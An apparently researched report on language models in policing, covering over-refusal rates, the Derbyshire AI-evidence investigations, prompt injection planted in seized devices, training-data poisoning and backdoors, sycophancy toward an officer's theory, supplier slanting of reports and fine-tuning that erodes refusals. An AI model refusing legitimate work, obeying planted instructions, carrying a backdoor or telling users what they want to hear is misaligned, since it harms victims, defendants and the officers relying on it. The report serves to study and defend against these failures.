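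According to the Missouri Sheriffs' Association, prosecutors in Oklahoma City advised caution in serious cases, and the police there decided not to use the drafting software for arrests, felonies or violent crimes. This limits the damage when review fails. But it also means officers can't use the tool for the reports that take the most work, and it depends on knowing early which cases are serious. A report of a minor argument may become important evidence if one of the people involved is found dead a month later.

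A force could also test its reviewers by putting known errors, such as a changed colour or a missing "I think", into a sample of training drafts and counting how many of them the officers find. Suppose 1 draft in 20 contains a serious error. If officers catch 80% of these errors, 1 signed report in 100 is still wrong, which is ten times the limit in the earlier example. If their attention fades and they catch only 40%, the figure rises to 3 in 100. The force would then have to improve the model, make officers review more slowly, or stop using the tool for statements on which a charge might depend.

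## Controllability: what the model should do, refuse and record

Controllability depends on who is responsible for the model, which is normally the police force rather than the officer using it. The force has to be able to set the model's limits and check that it keeps to them. Suppose a detective asks a model to make a victim's account sound stronger before it goes to a prosecutor, and the model does so. If the force forbids such changes but cannot detect them, it does not control the model, even though the model obeyed the detective.

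Control also differs from safety, in the sense of doing no harm. A model that refuses every request is harmless, but the force does not control it because it cannot get the model to summarise a case file. Control differs from reliability too, since a model can follow every rule the force sets and still put the wrong date in a summary.

A controllable model can still be given bad rules. A police force that wanted a list of peaceful protesters could have full control of the model that compiles it, so people outside the force have an interest in who sets the model's limits.

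### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

Harmful compliance means producing harmful output because someone asked for it. Harmful output includes content that helps someone do wrong, such as instructions for making a weapon, and content that directly harms a person, such as a false accusation in a case summary. Over-refusal means refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one.

General models are prone to over-refusal in police work, because officers have to read and write about abuse, drugs and weapons, which developers train these models to avoid. Over-refusal explains one model's near-zero score on the fraud messages in CPSDBench. More recent measurements of over-refusal come from cybersecurity and defence.

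*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests that students had typed while defending computer systems against professional attackers in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused, or gave only vague help, in 12.2% of cases, ranging from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By task, the rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing weaknesses an attacker could use), 34.3% for analysing malicious software and zero for reading logs.

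Requests with words like "exploit" or "payload" were refused 2.7 times as often as other requests. When Campbell and colleagues predicted refusals from such words and from claims to be authorised, they scored only 0.572, where 0.5 is chance. They scored 0.827 when they used a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning. This suggests that rephrasing requests would only partly reduce refusals, because someone who wants to stop malicious software has to ask much the same questions as someone who wants to write it.

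Students who said they were authorised, for instance by mentioning that they were on the defending team, were refused more often than those who did not (21.8% compared with 11.6%). When the researchers rewrote refused requests without these claims, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that fall could be chance, since a model may answer on the second try what it refused on the first. A plausible explanation for the effect is that attackers often claim to be security researchers, and a model has no way to check. Similarly, an offender could type "I am a detective and this is for a case" just as an officer could.

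Military questions produced much higher refusal rates. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had US Army veterans write 221 realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe, then tested 31 publicly available models on them. They also used other models to write 1,500 variations. The table shows outright refusals by five of the models.

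| Model | Refused, veterans' questions | Refused, AI-written variations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 8.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 45.1% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.3% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.2% | 80.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 98.2% | 83.5% |

These figures are weak evidence of how often soldiers meet refusals in ordinary work, because the veterans chose questions that were likely to cause them. FitzGerald and colleagues also work for a company that builds military models and benefits if general models look unsuitable. All 31 models refused the AI-written variations less often than the originals, so a police force that tests a model with questions written by another model may underestimate how often its officers will meet a refusal.

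No comparable refusal rate seems to exist for legal work or for ordinary police casework in English. The cybersecurity results suggest that an average would not be very informative. A model might help with every traffic report but refuse a third of a child-protection team's requests, and the force would still see a low overall rate.

A refusal also does more damage when nobody sees it. An officer who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or read the file themselves. Campbell and colleagues warn that an autonomous program might fail silently and report that it had finished. A program that summarises seized phones overnight could likewise skip the most serious messages and still produce a summary that looks complete.

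### Four requests

General safety training gives a police force some protection against harmful output, but its limits do not fit police work very well. Four requests that a police model might receive show where those limits fit badly and who should decide instead.

| Request | What the model should do | What the force's rules should settle | What the law should settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a child-abuse chat log | Summarise it plainly and cite the original messages | Who may open the log, and on which system | Who may hold the material, and what the defence may see |
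| Explain the signs of a drug laboratory | Describe the signs and dangers, but not how to make the drug | Whether specialists may ask for more detail | Very little |
| Reword a statement so that it meets the elements of an offence | Refuse to add facts, and point out what is missing | Which recordings, drafts and edits officers must keep | Penalties for fabrication, and access for the defence |
| Rank people who attended a protest | Refuse by default | Who may authorise a narrower task | Whether police may keep or analyse such a list at all |

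An investigator may need a summary of a chat log to find out quickly whether a child is still in danger. The model should report what the messages contain, including threats and plans to meet, in neutral language. It should refuse to write further messages in the chat or new sexual content about the child, whoever asks. The force should let only the investigators on the case see the log, and should process it on a suitable system, because uploading it to a public cloud service could trigger the supplier's own abuse detection.

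Any patrol officer might need to recognise a drug laboratory. The model can mention chemical smells, covered windows and stained glassware, and advise the officer to leave and call specialists, without explaining how to make the drug. A forensic chemist may need more detail, which the force could allow through the chemist's login.

The request to reword a statement is harder. The elements of an offence are the facts that a prosecutor has to prove, and in English law the elements of robbery include using force or making someone fear it. Suppose a shop assistant says, "He told me to open the till and I did, because I didn't want any trouble." A model could change the end to "because I thought he would hit me", which she may well have thought but didn't say.

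In a good answer, the model would refuse to change her reason, point out that the statement does not yet show force or fear, and suggest an open question such as "What did you think would happen if you said no?" Her reply would be evidence even if it did not help the case.

A force can't have the model refuse to reword anything, because officers routinely and legitimately turn rambling interviews into readable statements. Rewording is a problem when it changes the meaning, but a model can't reliably tell when that happens, and a detective who wanted a stronger statement could ask the model to "make it clearer". The force should therefore keep the recording and every draft, even when the request looks innocent. Rzeczpospolita's *Brytyjski wymiar sprawiedliwości zmaga się z nowym problemem. Chodzi o AI* reports that when Alex Murray of PoliceAI stopped some forces' AI work, his doubts about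 accuracy covered turning interview records into statements. He suggested that the same doubts applied to AI-written schedules of the evidence that police must disclose to the defence.

Whether a model should rank protesters is mainly a legal question. In *Catt v United Kingdom* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that British police had violated an elderly peace campaigner's right to privacy by keeping records of his attendance at protests. If the police are not allowed to keep a list of protesters, it does not matter how accurately a model ranks it. A request to find everyone seen on video throwing a bottle is different because it concerns a possible crime rather than attendance. A senior officer could authorise that search for a particular investigation.

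A model should help with the requests about the chat log and the drug laboratory, even though they are full of alarming words. The requests about the statement and the protest are more likely to harm an innocent person, and they could use bland office language. A model that refuses whatever resembles a dangerous request would tend to get all four wrong.

### Who sets the limits

The police force has a strong claim to set the model's limits itself, because it answers to the courts when a case goes wrong and knows that the person asking about grooming messages works in child protection. A supplier's default limits have to suit millions of anonymous users. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues object that these defaults rest on general and often vague principles that customers cannot change (*Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, 2026).

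Suppliers have reasons to keep their own limits. They sell to customers in many countries, including some where the law hardly restricts surveillance, and they may not want to take part in everything that is legal. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using only a person's traits or a profile to predict that they will commit a crime. They also forbid real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, and automated high-stakes police decisions without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 bars predictive policing, tracking people without their consent, and decisions about parole or sentencing. Anthropic said at the time that it still supported suitable back-office and analytical work.

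Either policy would probably prohibit ranking protesters by how dangerous they seem but allow summarising the chat log for an investigation. Neither policy specifically mentions rewording witness statements, although general rules against deception may cover it. Limits written for every customer are better at ruling out types of surveillance than at protecting the details of a case file.

A supplier also has to know what its customer is doing. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, but only after The Guardian reported that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud to store data from mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. The same month, the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic had refused to let contractors for US federal law enforcement agencies use its models for some surveillance work, which annoyed White House officials.

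The largest dispute came in February 2026, when Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's demand to permit every lawful use of its models, because it objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company went to court. The dispute shows that a supplier can hold to its limits even when it stands to lose the federal government as a customer. It also shows why a police force should not depend on one supplier, since the force could lose a tool in the middle of an investigation because of a disagreement over terms. A force can avoid this by running an open model on its own computers, but then no supplier can notice misuse.

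Civil-liberties campaigners have a different objection to leaving the matter to forces and suppliers: the people in the files have no say in the contract. Liberty Investigates' *Rape victims could have health data and sexual history trawled* covers concerns about one police AI tool. Baroness Newlove, as victims' commissioner, warned against returning to a system that "too often revictimises" people who come forward. Campaigners added that domestic abuse suspects commonly make false counter-claims to get the police to investigate the victim. A model that searched a victim's medical history for contradictions could help such a suspect, even if it followed the force's rules and the supplier's terms.

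It makes sense for a police force to decide which officers may use the model to summarise abuse material, because it knows their jobs and can correct a bad rule quickly. It should not make the final decision on whether the model may rank protesters or search victims' medical records. The people affected may never find out, so they may be unable to complain, and the force has its own interest in the result. Legislators and courts should set those limits, and an outside inspector should check that the force follows them. Suppliers' terms of use add useful protection where the law is weak, but a supplier can change them at any time.

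### Ways to enforce a limit

The simplest control is a system instruction, which is text that the software adds to every request. A force could write, "Never add a fact that the witness did not state", and change the wording the same afternoon if it caused problems. But the model receives the instruction as more text alongside the officer's request, so it may not always follow the instruction. It is also unclear whether an instruction can prevent over-refusal. Campbell and colleagues suspect that telling a model it is an authorised security assistant could cause more refusals. However, they tested claims made by users, not system instructions, and newer models may respond differently.

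A stricter method has a separate model check each request or draft against a written policy. Baracaldo and colleagues at IBM published a format for such policies. They explain that ordinary access rules determine whether a user may open a file, but not what a reply may contain. Each entry in their format describes a risk, lists what a reply may and may not contain, and specifies how the model should decline. It can also name an "exception", a code that the software records or passes on when a reply breaks the rule.

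For witness statements, a policy entry might ban the model from stating any fact that is not in the recording, let it list the elements that still need evidence, and refer exceptions to a supervisor. A lawyer could read and correct this entry without knowing how to program. The force could keep every version, so that at a trial in 2028 it could show which rule applied in March 2026. The policy would still apply if the force changed models, because the checker is separate from the model.

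The checker can make mistakes too. To enforce the rule about missing facts, it needs the transcript as well as the draft, and it has to detect when the draft drops a witness's "I think". It may also over-refuse. When FitzGerald and colleagues used only a language model to count refusals, it marked many full answers as refusals, typically because the violent content triggered its own safety training. They got better results by first searching for phrases such as "I can't" and sending only those answers to the model. A police force that uses a general model to check abuse summaries could have the same problem, and should test the checker on real material first.

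Permissions are more predictable because ordinary software enforces them. If only six investigators are allowed to open the child-abuse log, the software can block everyone else regardless of what they type. It can also select tools and policies based on the user's login, which is much better proof of authority than a claim in the prompt.

Permissions do not reveal why someone wants a file. In September 2026 a court jailed two call handlers from Derbyshire's police control room. One had passed police information to a man with links to crime, and the other had looked at records without authorisation and photographed them. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, notes in *Call handlers jailed for misusing police systems* that call handlers have access to confidential data as part of the job. The case did not involve AI, but a language model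 that summarises records would make the same misuse faster.

Logs cover some of what permissions miss. Thorne lists questions a defence lawyer might ask about AI-assisted evidence, including what information the model received, what it produced, and whether anyone changed the output afterwards. To answer, a force needs a record of who made each request and when, the full prompt, the documents retrieved, the output, every later edit, and the model and policy versions in use. The officer must not be able to delete these records, and someone has to review them. Because the logs contain case material, they need the same protection as the case files.

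A lack of recorded misuse proves little without such checks. Dorset Police found no disciplinary proceedings for misuse of AI between January 2023 and May 2026, which could mean that its officers followed the rules or that nobody checked whether they did.

Safety fine-tuning can change what a model tends to refuse. With examples of useful answers to legitimate requests about abuse and drugs, and of refusals to alter evidence, it could reduce both needless refusals and harmful compliance without a long instruction. But the change is hard to inspect, it applies to every user of the adapted model, and reversing it may mean going back to an older version. Further training on police material can also accidentally weaken refusals. Fine-tuning is therefore better for improving the model's general behavior than for enforcing a rule that may change next month or apply only to one team.

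Many forces still rely mainly on written rules for staff. The San Diego Commission on Police Practices' *Policy Standing Committee Agenda* (2025) includes a model policy that the Future Policing Institute wrote in April 2024. Under this policy, only trained staff may use generative AI, except with a supervisor's permission or in an emergency. Staff need the chief's approval to enter confidential information and the department's approval to use a language model for a report that will go to a prosecutor. The policy also covers personal devices, calls for public disclosure of the tools in use, and allows random audits. These rules are sensible, but they would not stop an officer from pasting a victim's statement into a chatbot at home.

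### The Derbyshire investigations

Two investigations in Derbyshire in 2026 concern alleged breaches of this kind. They are easy to confuse because both involve a detective from the same force and the use of AI in criminal cases.

The first became public in June. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that the force had removed an officer from frontline duties and was investigating an allegation that the officer perverted the course of justice by using AI systems to create evidential material in several cases. Irish Legal News' *England* cites unnamed sources who claim that the detective had an AI chatbot prepare victim impact statements and case summaries, and prompted it to make the statements as powerful as possible and to support charging decisions. One source said the officer had used "good-sounding words" to get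 outcomes he believed were justified. The Crown Prosecution Service was in contact with defence lawyers, and some rape convictions were under review. Thorne wrote in late August that no charges had been brought.

The other investigation concerns a detective's alleged use of Microsoft's Copilot. LBC's *Police watchdog investigating detective over ‘inappropriate’ use of AI* (2026) reports that Derbyshire's police force referred the detective to the watchdog on 23 June after reviewing the officer's use of AI, and that the watchdog began investigating in August. The detective is alleged to have used AI to create policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions, and to have entered sensitive operational and personal data (IOPC, 2026). In a criminal investigation, a policy decision is a recorded choice about how to run the case, such as whom to treat as a suspect. The officer is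 under investigation for gross misconduct, a disciplinary matter that can end in dismissal. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reported on 23 October that there had been no finding.

The two investigations appear to concern different officers. HuffPost Greece, drawing on the BBC and the Financial Times, describes the detective in the June case as another officer. It also cites a Financial Times report that the Copilot case involves a detective chief inspector who allegedly used AI for decision logs, which record the reasons for each step of an investigation. The defence can ask to see these logs. If a model wrote the reasons afterwards, the logs would falsely appear to record the officer's thinking.

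Different controls could have helped in each case. If the evidence allegations are true and the detective used the force's own system, a checker could have flagged prompts that asked for a stronger statement, and a supervisor could have compared saved drafts with what the victim had said. But the sources describe the tool only as an AI chatbot, so it may have been a public service outside the force's network. The force would then have had neither a checker nor a log, and could only have noticed that the finished documents did not match the interviews.

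In the Copilot case, the force already had a written rule. In May 2025 it authorised Copilot for drafting reports and summarising information, provided nobody entered operational, sensitive or personal data. Access permissions would have helped little, since detectives are entitled to read the files on their own cases. Software that recognises names and case numbers could have blocked some of the text before it reached Copilot, and regular log checks could have revealed the alleged use for risk decisions. The watchdog is examining 13 months of the officer's Copilot use, up to June 2026, and if the misuse started early in that period, the force took a long time to notice it.

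The rule may also have been part of the problem. An officer could follow it while drafting a paper on shift patterns, but hardly while drafting a crime report, which consists almost entirely of operational and personal data. An officer told that Copilot is for reports and summaries could easily misunderstand what the force allows.

The watchdog raised a similar concern in October 2026, when it wrote to the National Police Chiefs' Council about officers who might commit misconduct without realising it. In the IOPC's announcement, its director general, Rachel Watson, asked for clear conditions of use, frequent updates, and policies "designed around operational reality". She also wanted practical training in using AI, not just awareness of the rules. The watchdog was then running two independent investigations into alleged gross misconduct involving AI, and it knew of others that forces had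 handled themselves.

Better guidance would help an officer who wants to save time and does not know the limits, but it would do much less to stop one who deliberately asks a model to strengthen a weak case. A force has to plan for both. The honest officer also needs an approved system that can lawfully hold case data, because otherwise the only choices are to do the paperwork by hand or break the rule.

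## Manipulated results: who can bend the output and how

Manipulation is deliberate influence on a model's output by someone with an interest in the result. Unnamed sources allege that a Derbyshire detective used a chatbot to make victims' statements as powerful as possible, which would be manipulation if true.

Unintended errors can do as much damage. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time*, describe an Australian test of Axon's Draft One on a past case. The draft included a claim that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, although she had said on camera that there were no threats. Bias inherited from records is also unintended. Calder and colleagues warn that a model trained on text that blames victims may write text that blames them too.

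A police force can estimate how often a tool makes accidental errors by checking a sample of ordinary drafts. But even three thousand correct drafts reveal little about a draft based on text that a suspect wrote, because a manipulator chooses which case to interfere with and can try something else when a defence works.

The manipulator may be a suspect or other outsider whose text the model reads, someone who can alter training records, the officer who words the request, or the supplier.

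### Instructions hidden in evidence

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens. The software's standing instructions might come first, then the officer's request, then 400 pages of messages from a seized phone. Developers put markers between these parts and train the model to give some parts more authority than others. But the model learns this only as a tendency, so a sentence in the phone messages can still affect the output as if the officer had typed it.

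In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts text in a document that tells the model to do something the user did not ask for, such as leaving one contact out of a summary. Engineers largely solved the similar problem of SQL injection by sending data to the database separately from commands. This separation is much harder with a language model, which has to interpret the evidence to summarise it.

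The problem is worse for police than for most users because much of what they read comes from people with a reason to mislead them. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, point out that a suspect controls a phone's contents until the police seize it, and that the examiner then has to read those contents closely. Emails and public tips are even easier to exploit, since anyone can send one, including someone who wants to frame a rival.

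The examiner may never see the planted text. White letters on a white page are invisible to a person, but software extracts them with the rest of the text and passes them to the model. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes related tricks, including fonts that show one character on the screen while software extracts another.

Breitinger and colleagues demonstrated three attacks using only text planted on a seized device. One changed the model's reported conclusion, another wrote the attacker's content to the analyst's computer, and the third made the computer connect to the internet, which could warn a suspect that someone was examining the device. The last two work only if the model can write files or use the network. Breitinger and colleagues describe the attacks as viable under specific circumstances, and the demonstrations don't show how often they would work.

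A suspect usually won't know which software the police use. However, a commercial forensic product comes with the same prompts for every customer, so a suspect who guesses the right product and can get a copy could rehearse the attack on it.

People already hide instructions in documents they expect a model to read. *PhantomLint* (2025) reports finding them in many CVs, almost all telling the model to recommend the candidate, and in academic papers and student theses. Breitinger and colleagues write about closing the gap before such attacks reach casework, which suggests they know of no such attack in a real criminal case.

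### How often injection works

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) planted instructions in files and other material that 19 models encountered during computer tasks. Without defences, the models carried out the planted instructions in an average of 19.6% of runs. The rate was 22.0% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which a force could run itself, and 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most vulnerable. More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-5 followed the planted instructions in 26.3% of the attacks, compared with 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 also completed the user's own task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user could easily have missed the attack.

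*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to cause the harmful action and stay hidden from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even 0.5% is a poor safeguard against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

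1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If attempts are independent and each has a 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. At 8.5%, 26 attempts give about a 90% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and some models may resist a whole type of attack. The competitors could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. A suspect would usually know much less, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

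Falsifying a document may be easier than getting a model to take a harmful action. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), 65.1% of 3,000 injections into industrial documents succeeded. Falsification was the most successful type of attack, working 74% to 97% of the time depending on the task. This kind of attack is closer to what a suspect would want from a police summary, although a maintenance record is very different from a chat log.

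Nguyen and colleagues also tested defences, on tasks and attacks where the models were especially vulnerable. Without a defence, 58.2% of these attacks worked. Explicitly warning the model about planted commands cut this to 14.3%. Labelling each piece of outside text with its source reduced the rate by 32.5 percentage points, and paraphrasing the text reduced it by 16.3. Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, two separate models that screen text for danger, left it at about 44%. The warning took few resources but could make a model less useful. It lowered the task completion rate of Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, by 16.9 percentage points.

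The software around a model also greatly affects whether an attack works. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22.4% worked again. A police force therefore can't infer its own risk from a published attack success rate for the model alone. Breitinger and colleagues know of no benchmark that measures whether an attack planted in evidence affects the forensic conclusion.

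These defences also look for instructions, so they can miss a planted lie. A suspect could add a fake chat in which his cousin admits to owning the drugs. The chat contains no command for the software to detect, and it could fool a human examiner too. False claims do not always mislead models. Breitinger and colleagues cite a test in which comments falsely stating that someone had already audited a piece of code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models. But a model that summarises thousands of messages may repeat the confession without checking whether the cousin's phone ever sent it.

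### Poisoned training records

Poisoning means planting examples in training data to change how the model behaves. The attacker often wants a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a certain trigger appears. For instance, if a model grades incident logs, an attacker might want it to report nothing whenever a log mentions a particular nightclub. The model would grade other logs normally, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the problem.

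Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs is nearly constant across the model sizes they tested. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a very large model. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish.

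Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, which contained more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model's.

The study's fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to police. Souly and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. They varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, but the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They got the same result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service.

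A police force therefore can't rely on diluting bad examples with good ones. But the figure of 250 comes from models trained from scratch and poisoned to produce gibberish, so it isn't a safety threshold for fine-tuning. A force with 2,000 examples could be vulnerable to fewer than 250 poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a fine-tuned model treat chosen words as negative.

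A small training set has the advantage that people can read all of it. If 250 of 2,000 examples are poisoned, one in every eight that a reviewer reads will be poisoned, on average. The same 250 in a set of 100,000 would be one in 400, and the attack could be just as effective.

The study also doesn't show that an outsider could get poisoned examples into a police training set. Its attackers controlled both the request and the answer. Someone who files false crime reports online controls only the text, while an officer grades it. An insider who writes and grades records has much more power. Distillation could give outsiders more influence. If a force uses one model to label the records that train another, an instruction planted in a report may cause the first model to produce a wrong answer that ends up in the second's training data.

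Further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training, so a police force cannot assume that later training will remove them.

### Questions that suggest their answer

An officer can steer a model by stating a view, without hiding anything in the evidence. Models tend to agree with a user's view even when it is wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Training on human judgements may encourage it, since people often prefer answers that agree with them and the reward model learns that preference.

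*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions, asking each question alone, with a correct opinion, and with an incorrect one. User opinions swayed every model. The effect was strongest when the wording presented the opinion as shared with the model, such as "we think", and weakest when it attributed the opinion to another AI. Larger models adopted wrong opinions less often but were no better at recovering from their own errors.

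*SWAY* (2026) measured how much a model's answer changes when the user leans one way and then the other. The six models tested agreed more when the user stated a view more firmly, and commands were the strongest and most consistent trigger. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites work on personal advice in which AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

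Detectives may well write to a model in this way. Suppose a witness thought she saw Danny from number 12 trying the van doors, but saw the man only from behind. An officer types, "We think Danny did it. Summarise the evidence against him." Because the officer asked only for the evidence against Danny, the summary might say that a neighbour identified him at about ten o'clock and leave out how little she saw.

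How often this happens with case files is uncertain. The study of 14 models used questions with known answers, but a summary can favour one theory through what it leaves out. Intent is also hard to judge, because an officer who sincerely suspects Danny could type the same words as one who wants to frame him, and would get the same summary.

Calder and colleagues warn that a user could override the fixed prompts in a police tool through prompt injection. A user might also find out which categories of information an automatic redaction tool removes, then change them. A simpler method is to ask the same neutral question several times and keep the most useful answer, which can work because answers vary from run to run.

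### Could a supplier slant its own reports?

Companies that sell report-writing models also sell much of the equipment that appears in police reports. Stanley (2026), writing for the ACLU in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, argues that this gives the companies a reason to train their models to leave out their own products or make them look good.

His main precedent is Vigilant Solutions, which makes licence-plate readers. In a training slide, the company advised police to leave the readers out of reports where possible. It also claimed that it never tried to hide anything from the court and that the law allowed police to omit methods that offenders could learn to defeat. Motorola Solutions bought Vigilant in 2019 and now also sells an AI report-writing product. Axon sells licence-plate readers, drones and Tasers alongside Draft One, and is the largest supplier of body cameras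 to American police, according to EFF.

This kind of omission could matter in court. If an automated plate reader makes an error and police stop the wrong car, a report that says only "officers located the vehicle" hides the mistake. The defence may never learn that police used a plate reader, and so may not know to question its accuracy.

Stanley also argues that suppliers are able to manipulate the output. Outsiders know little about which models Draft One uses, how Axon fine-tunes them or what its prompt contains. He compares the risk to the diesel scandal, in which Volkswagen wrote software to detect and cheat on emissions tests.

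All this is evidence that suppliers have the motive and opportunity to manipulate results. Stanley doubts that any of these companies is doing so yet, and the Vigilant slide was advice to human officers, written before Motorola bought the company. Suppliers also have a strong reason not to try, because if a hidden instruction came to light, defence lawyers could challenge every case in which police had used the product. That may not deter every supplier, since Volkswagen took a similar risk.

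Axon's *detailed description of use case draft one customized rules* explains a feature that compares drafts with officers' finished reports and learns which changes a department usually makes. Axon writes that the resulting rules cover style and formatting, "not content", and that the company can review them before the department receives them.

That is the company's own account, and it describes one feature, not how Axon trains its models. Style can also be hard to separate from content. If officers regularly delete mentions of licence-plate readers, software that looks for recurring edits might learn to omit those mentions, even if nobody at Axon wants that. Axon's review could catch such a rule, but a department would have to trust Axon to object to an omission that might suit the company.

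### Which defence stops whom

No single defence works against everyone. The table shows what each can do about each kind of manipulator.

| Defence | Suspect or other outsider | Someone altering training records | Officer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance of training data | No help | Reveals changes and suspicious sources | No help | Helps only if the supplier shares its records |
| Separating evidence from instructions | Stops many planted commands, but not lies | No help | No help | No help |
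| Comparison runs | Can reveal a document's effect | Can reveal a backdoor | Can reveal leading questions | Can reveal omissions |
| Preserved originals | Examiner can reread the source | Force can restore the record | Others can see prompts and drafts | Others can see what a draft left out |
| Access for the defence | Helps a defendant whom someone has framed | Helps if it covers training records | Strong check | Helps if it covers the supplier's system |

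Provenance means a record of where each training example came from, who labelled it and who changed it. A force can also store a hash of each example, which is a short code computed from the text. If anyone edits the text, its hash changes. These measures won't stop an officer from filing a false record in the normal way. But once someone discovers the false record, the force can find that officer's other examples, remove them and train a new adapter. The force can't do the same for a general model, because only the developer could trace the billions of documents used to train it.

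A police force can use the labels and warnings that Nguyen and colleagues tested to separate evidence from instructions. It can also limit what the model can do. If a model can only read, planted text may corrupt its conclusions but can't make it send a message to the suspect. Examiners should also be able to see the extracted text that the model receives, so that they can spot white letters on a white page.

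Comparison runs help against more kinds of manipulator than any other technical defence here. A supervisor could ask for the evidence that Danny did it, then for the evidence that he did not, and see whether "only from behind" appears in just one summary. Running a request again without a suspicious document would show how much that document affected the answer. To look for a backdoor, the force could compare the fine-tuned model with the original on live cases, where the trigger might appear. It could also have a second supplier's model summarise the same recording, to check whether a Taser is missing from the report.

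The drawback is that a model's answers also vary by chance, so the force would need to run each version several times to tell a real effect from noise. Telling the model not to be sycophantic takes less work, but *SWAY* found that this can backfire and that having the model reason about the opposite framing worked better.

Preserving the original evidence makes manipulation possible to prove, though it does not prevent it. Forensic examiners already compute a hash of a seized phone's contents and work on a copy. Cellebrite's *can you use chatgpt or claude to analyze ufdr data* advertises answers that link back to the original item on the phone. These links make a false claim easier to check, but they do not reveal messages that an answer leaves out. Written reports can be checked against the recording and the force's logs, as long as the logs include drafts that an officer rejected.

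Police sometimes turn such safeguards off. Mother Jones' *Government documents show police disabling AI oversight tools* (2025) reports that Draft One could insert obvious errors to check that officers were reading, and require a minimum amount of editing. In the records it obtained, departments had almost always switched these features off. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, also turned off a notice that AI had written the report. A captain there wrote that he could "almost guarantee" that such reports had been used in plea deals. EFF found that it was often impossible to tell which parts of a Draft One report the AI had written.

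Giving the defence access is the strongest check on an officer, because the defendant has the best reason to look for a leading prompt. It is less likely to expose a suspect who planted text on his own phone, since his lawyer has no reason to point it out. Access also depends on the defence knowing that police used AI, which Lafayette's reports did not reveal.

Police1 reports that the lawyer Eric Atstupenas told police chiefs that an agency should be able to prove how a report was created. He cited a Chicago case in which a federal judge questioned immigration agents' credibility. At least one agent had used ChatGPT for a use-of-force report, and the judge found differences between official accounts and the video. An appeals court later vacated the judge's injunction because the dispute had become moot, so the case set no binding rule on AI-written reports.

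Full access has drawbacks. Hertfordshire's trial of ADA created extra work because police had to disclose every version of a transcript and statement. Calder and colleagues add that a long series of drafts could suggest that police had influenced the witness, even if each change was innocent. There is also no agreement on who could explain such a tool to a court, or how much they would need to reveal about how it works. The supplier may have gone out of business by the time a case reaches court, or may not respond. A force could reduce that risk with a contract that requires the supplier to preserve each version and provide an expert when a court needs one.

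## How domain fine-tuning weakens safety training, and what preserves it

A model can lose its refusals without anyone trying to remove them. Suppose a model refuses to help an officer find an ex-partner's address. The force then trains it on thousands of incident logs to make it better at grading signs of mental ill health. The logs have nothing to do with ex-partners, but the model may now help the officer find the address, because the training changed weights that the refusal depended on.

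Qi and colleagues (2023) made this problem widely known in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 or fewer harmful examples, which largely undid safety training that had used thousands or even millions of examples. The models then helped with harmful requests they had not seen in training. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) summarises the study as finding that safety also fell when the models were fine-tuned on harmless data such as Alpaca or Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions and answers.

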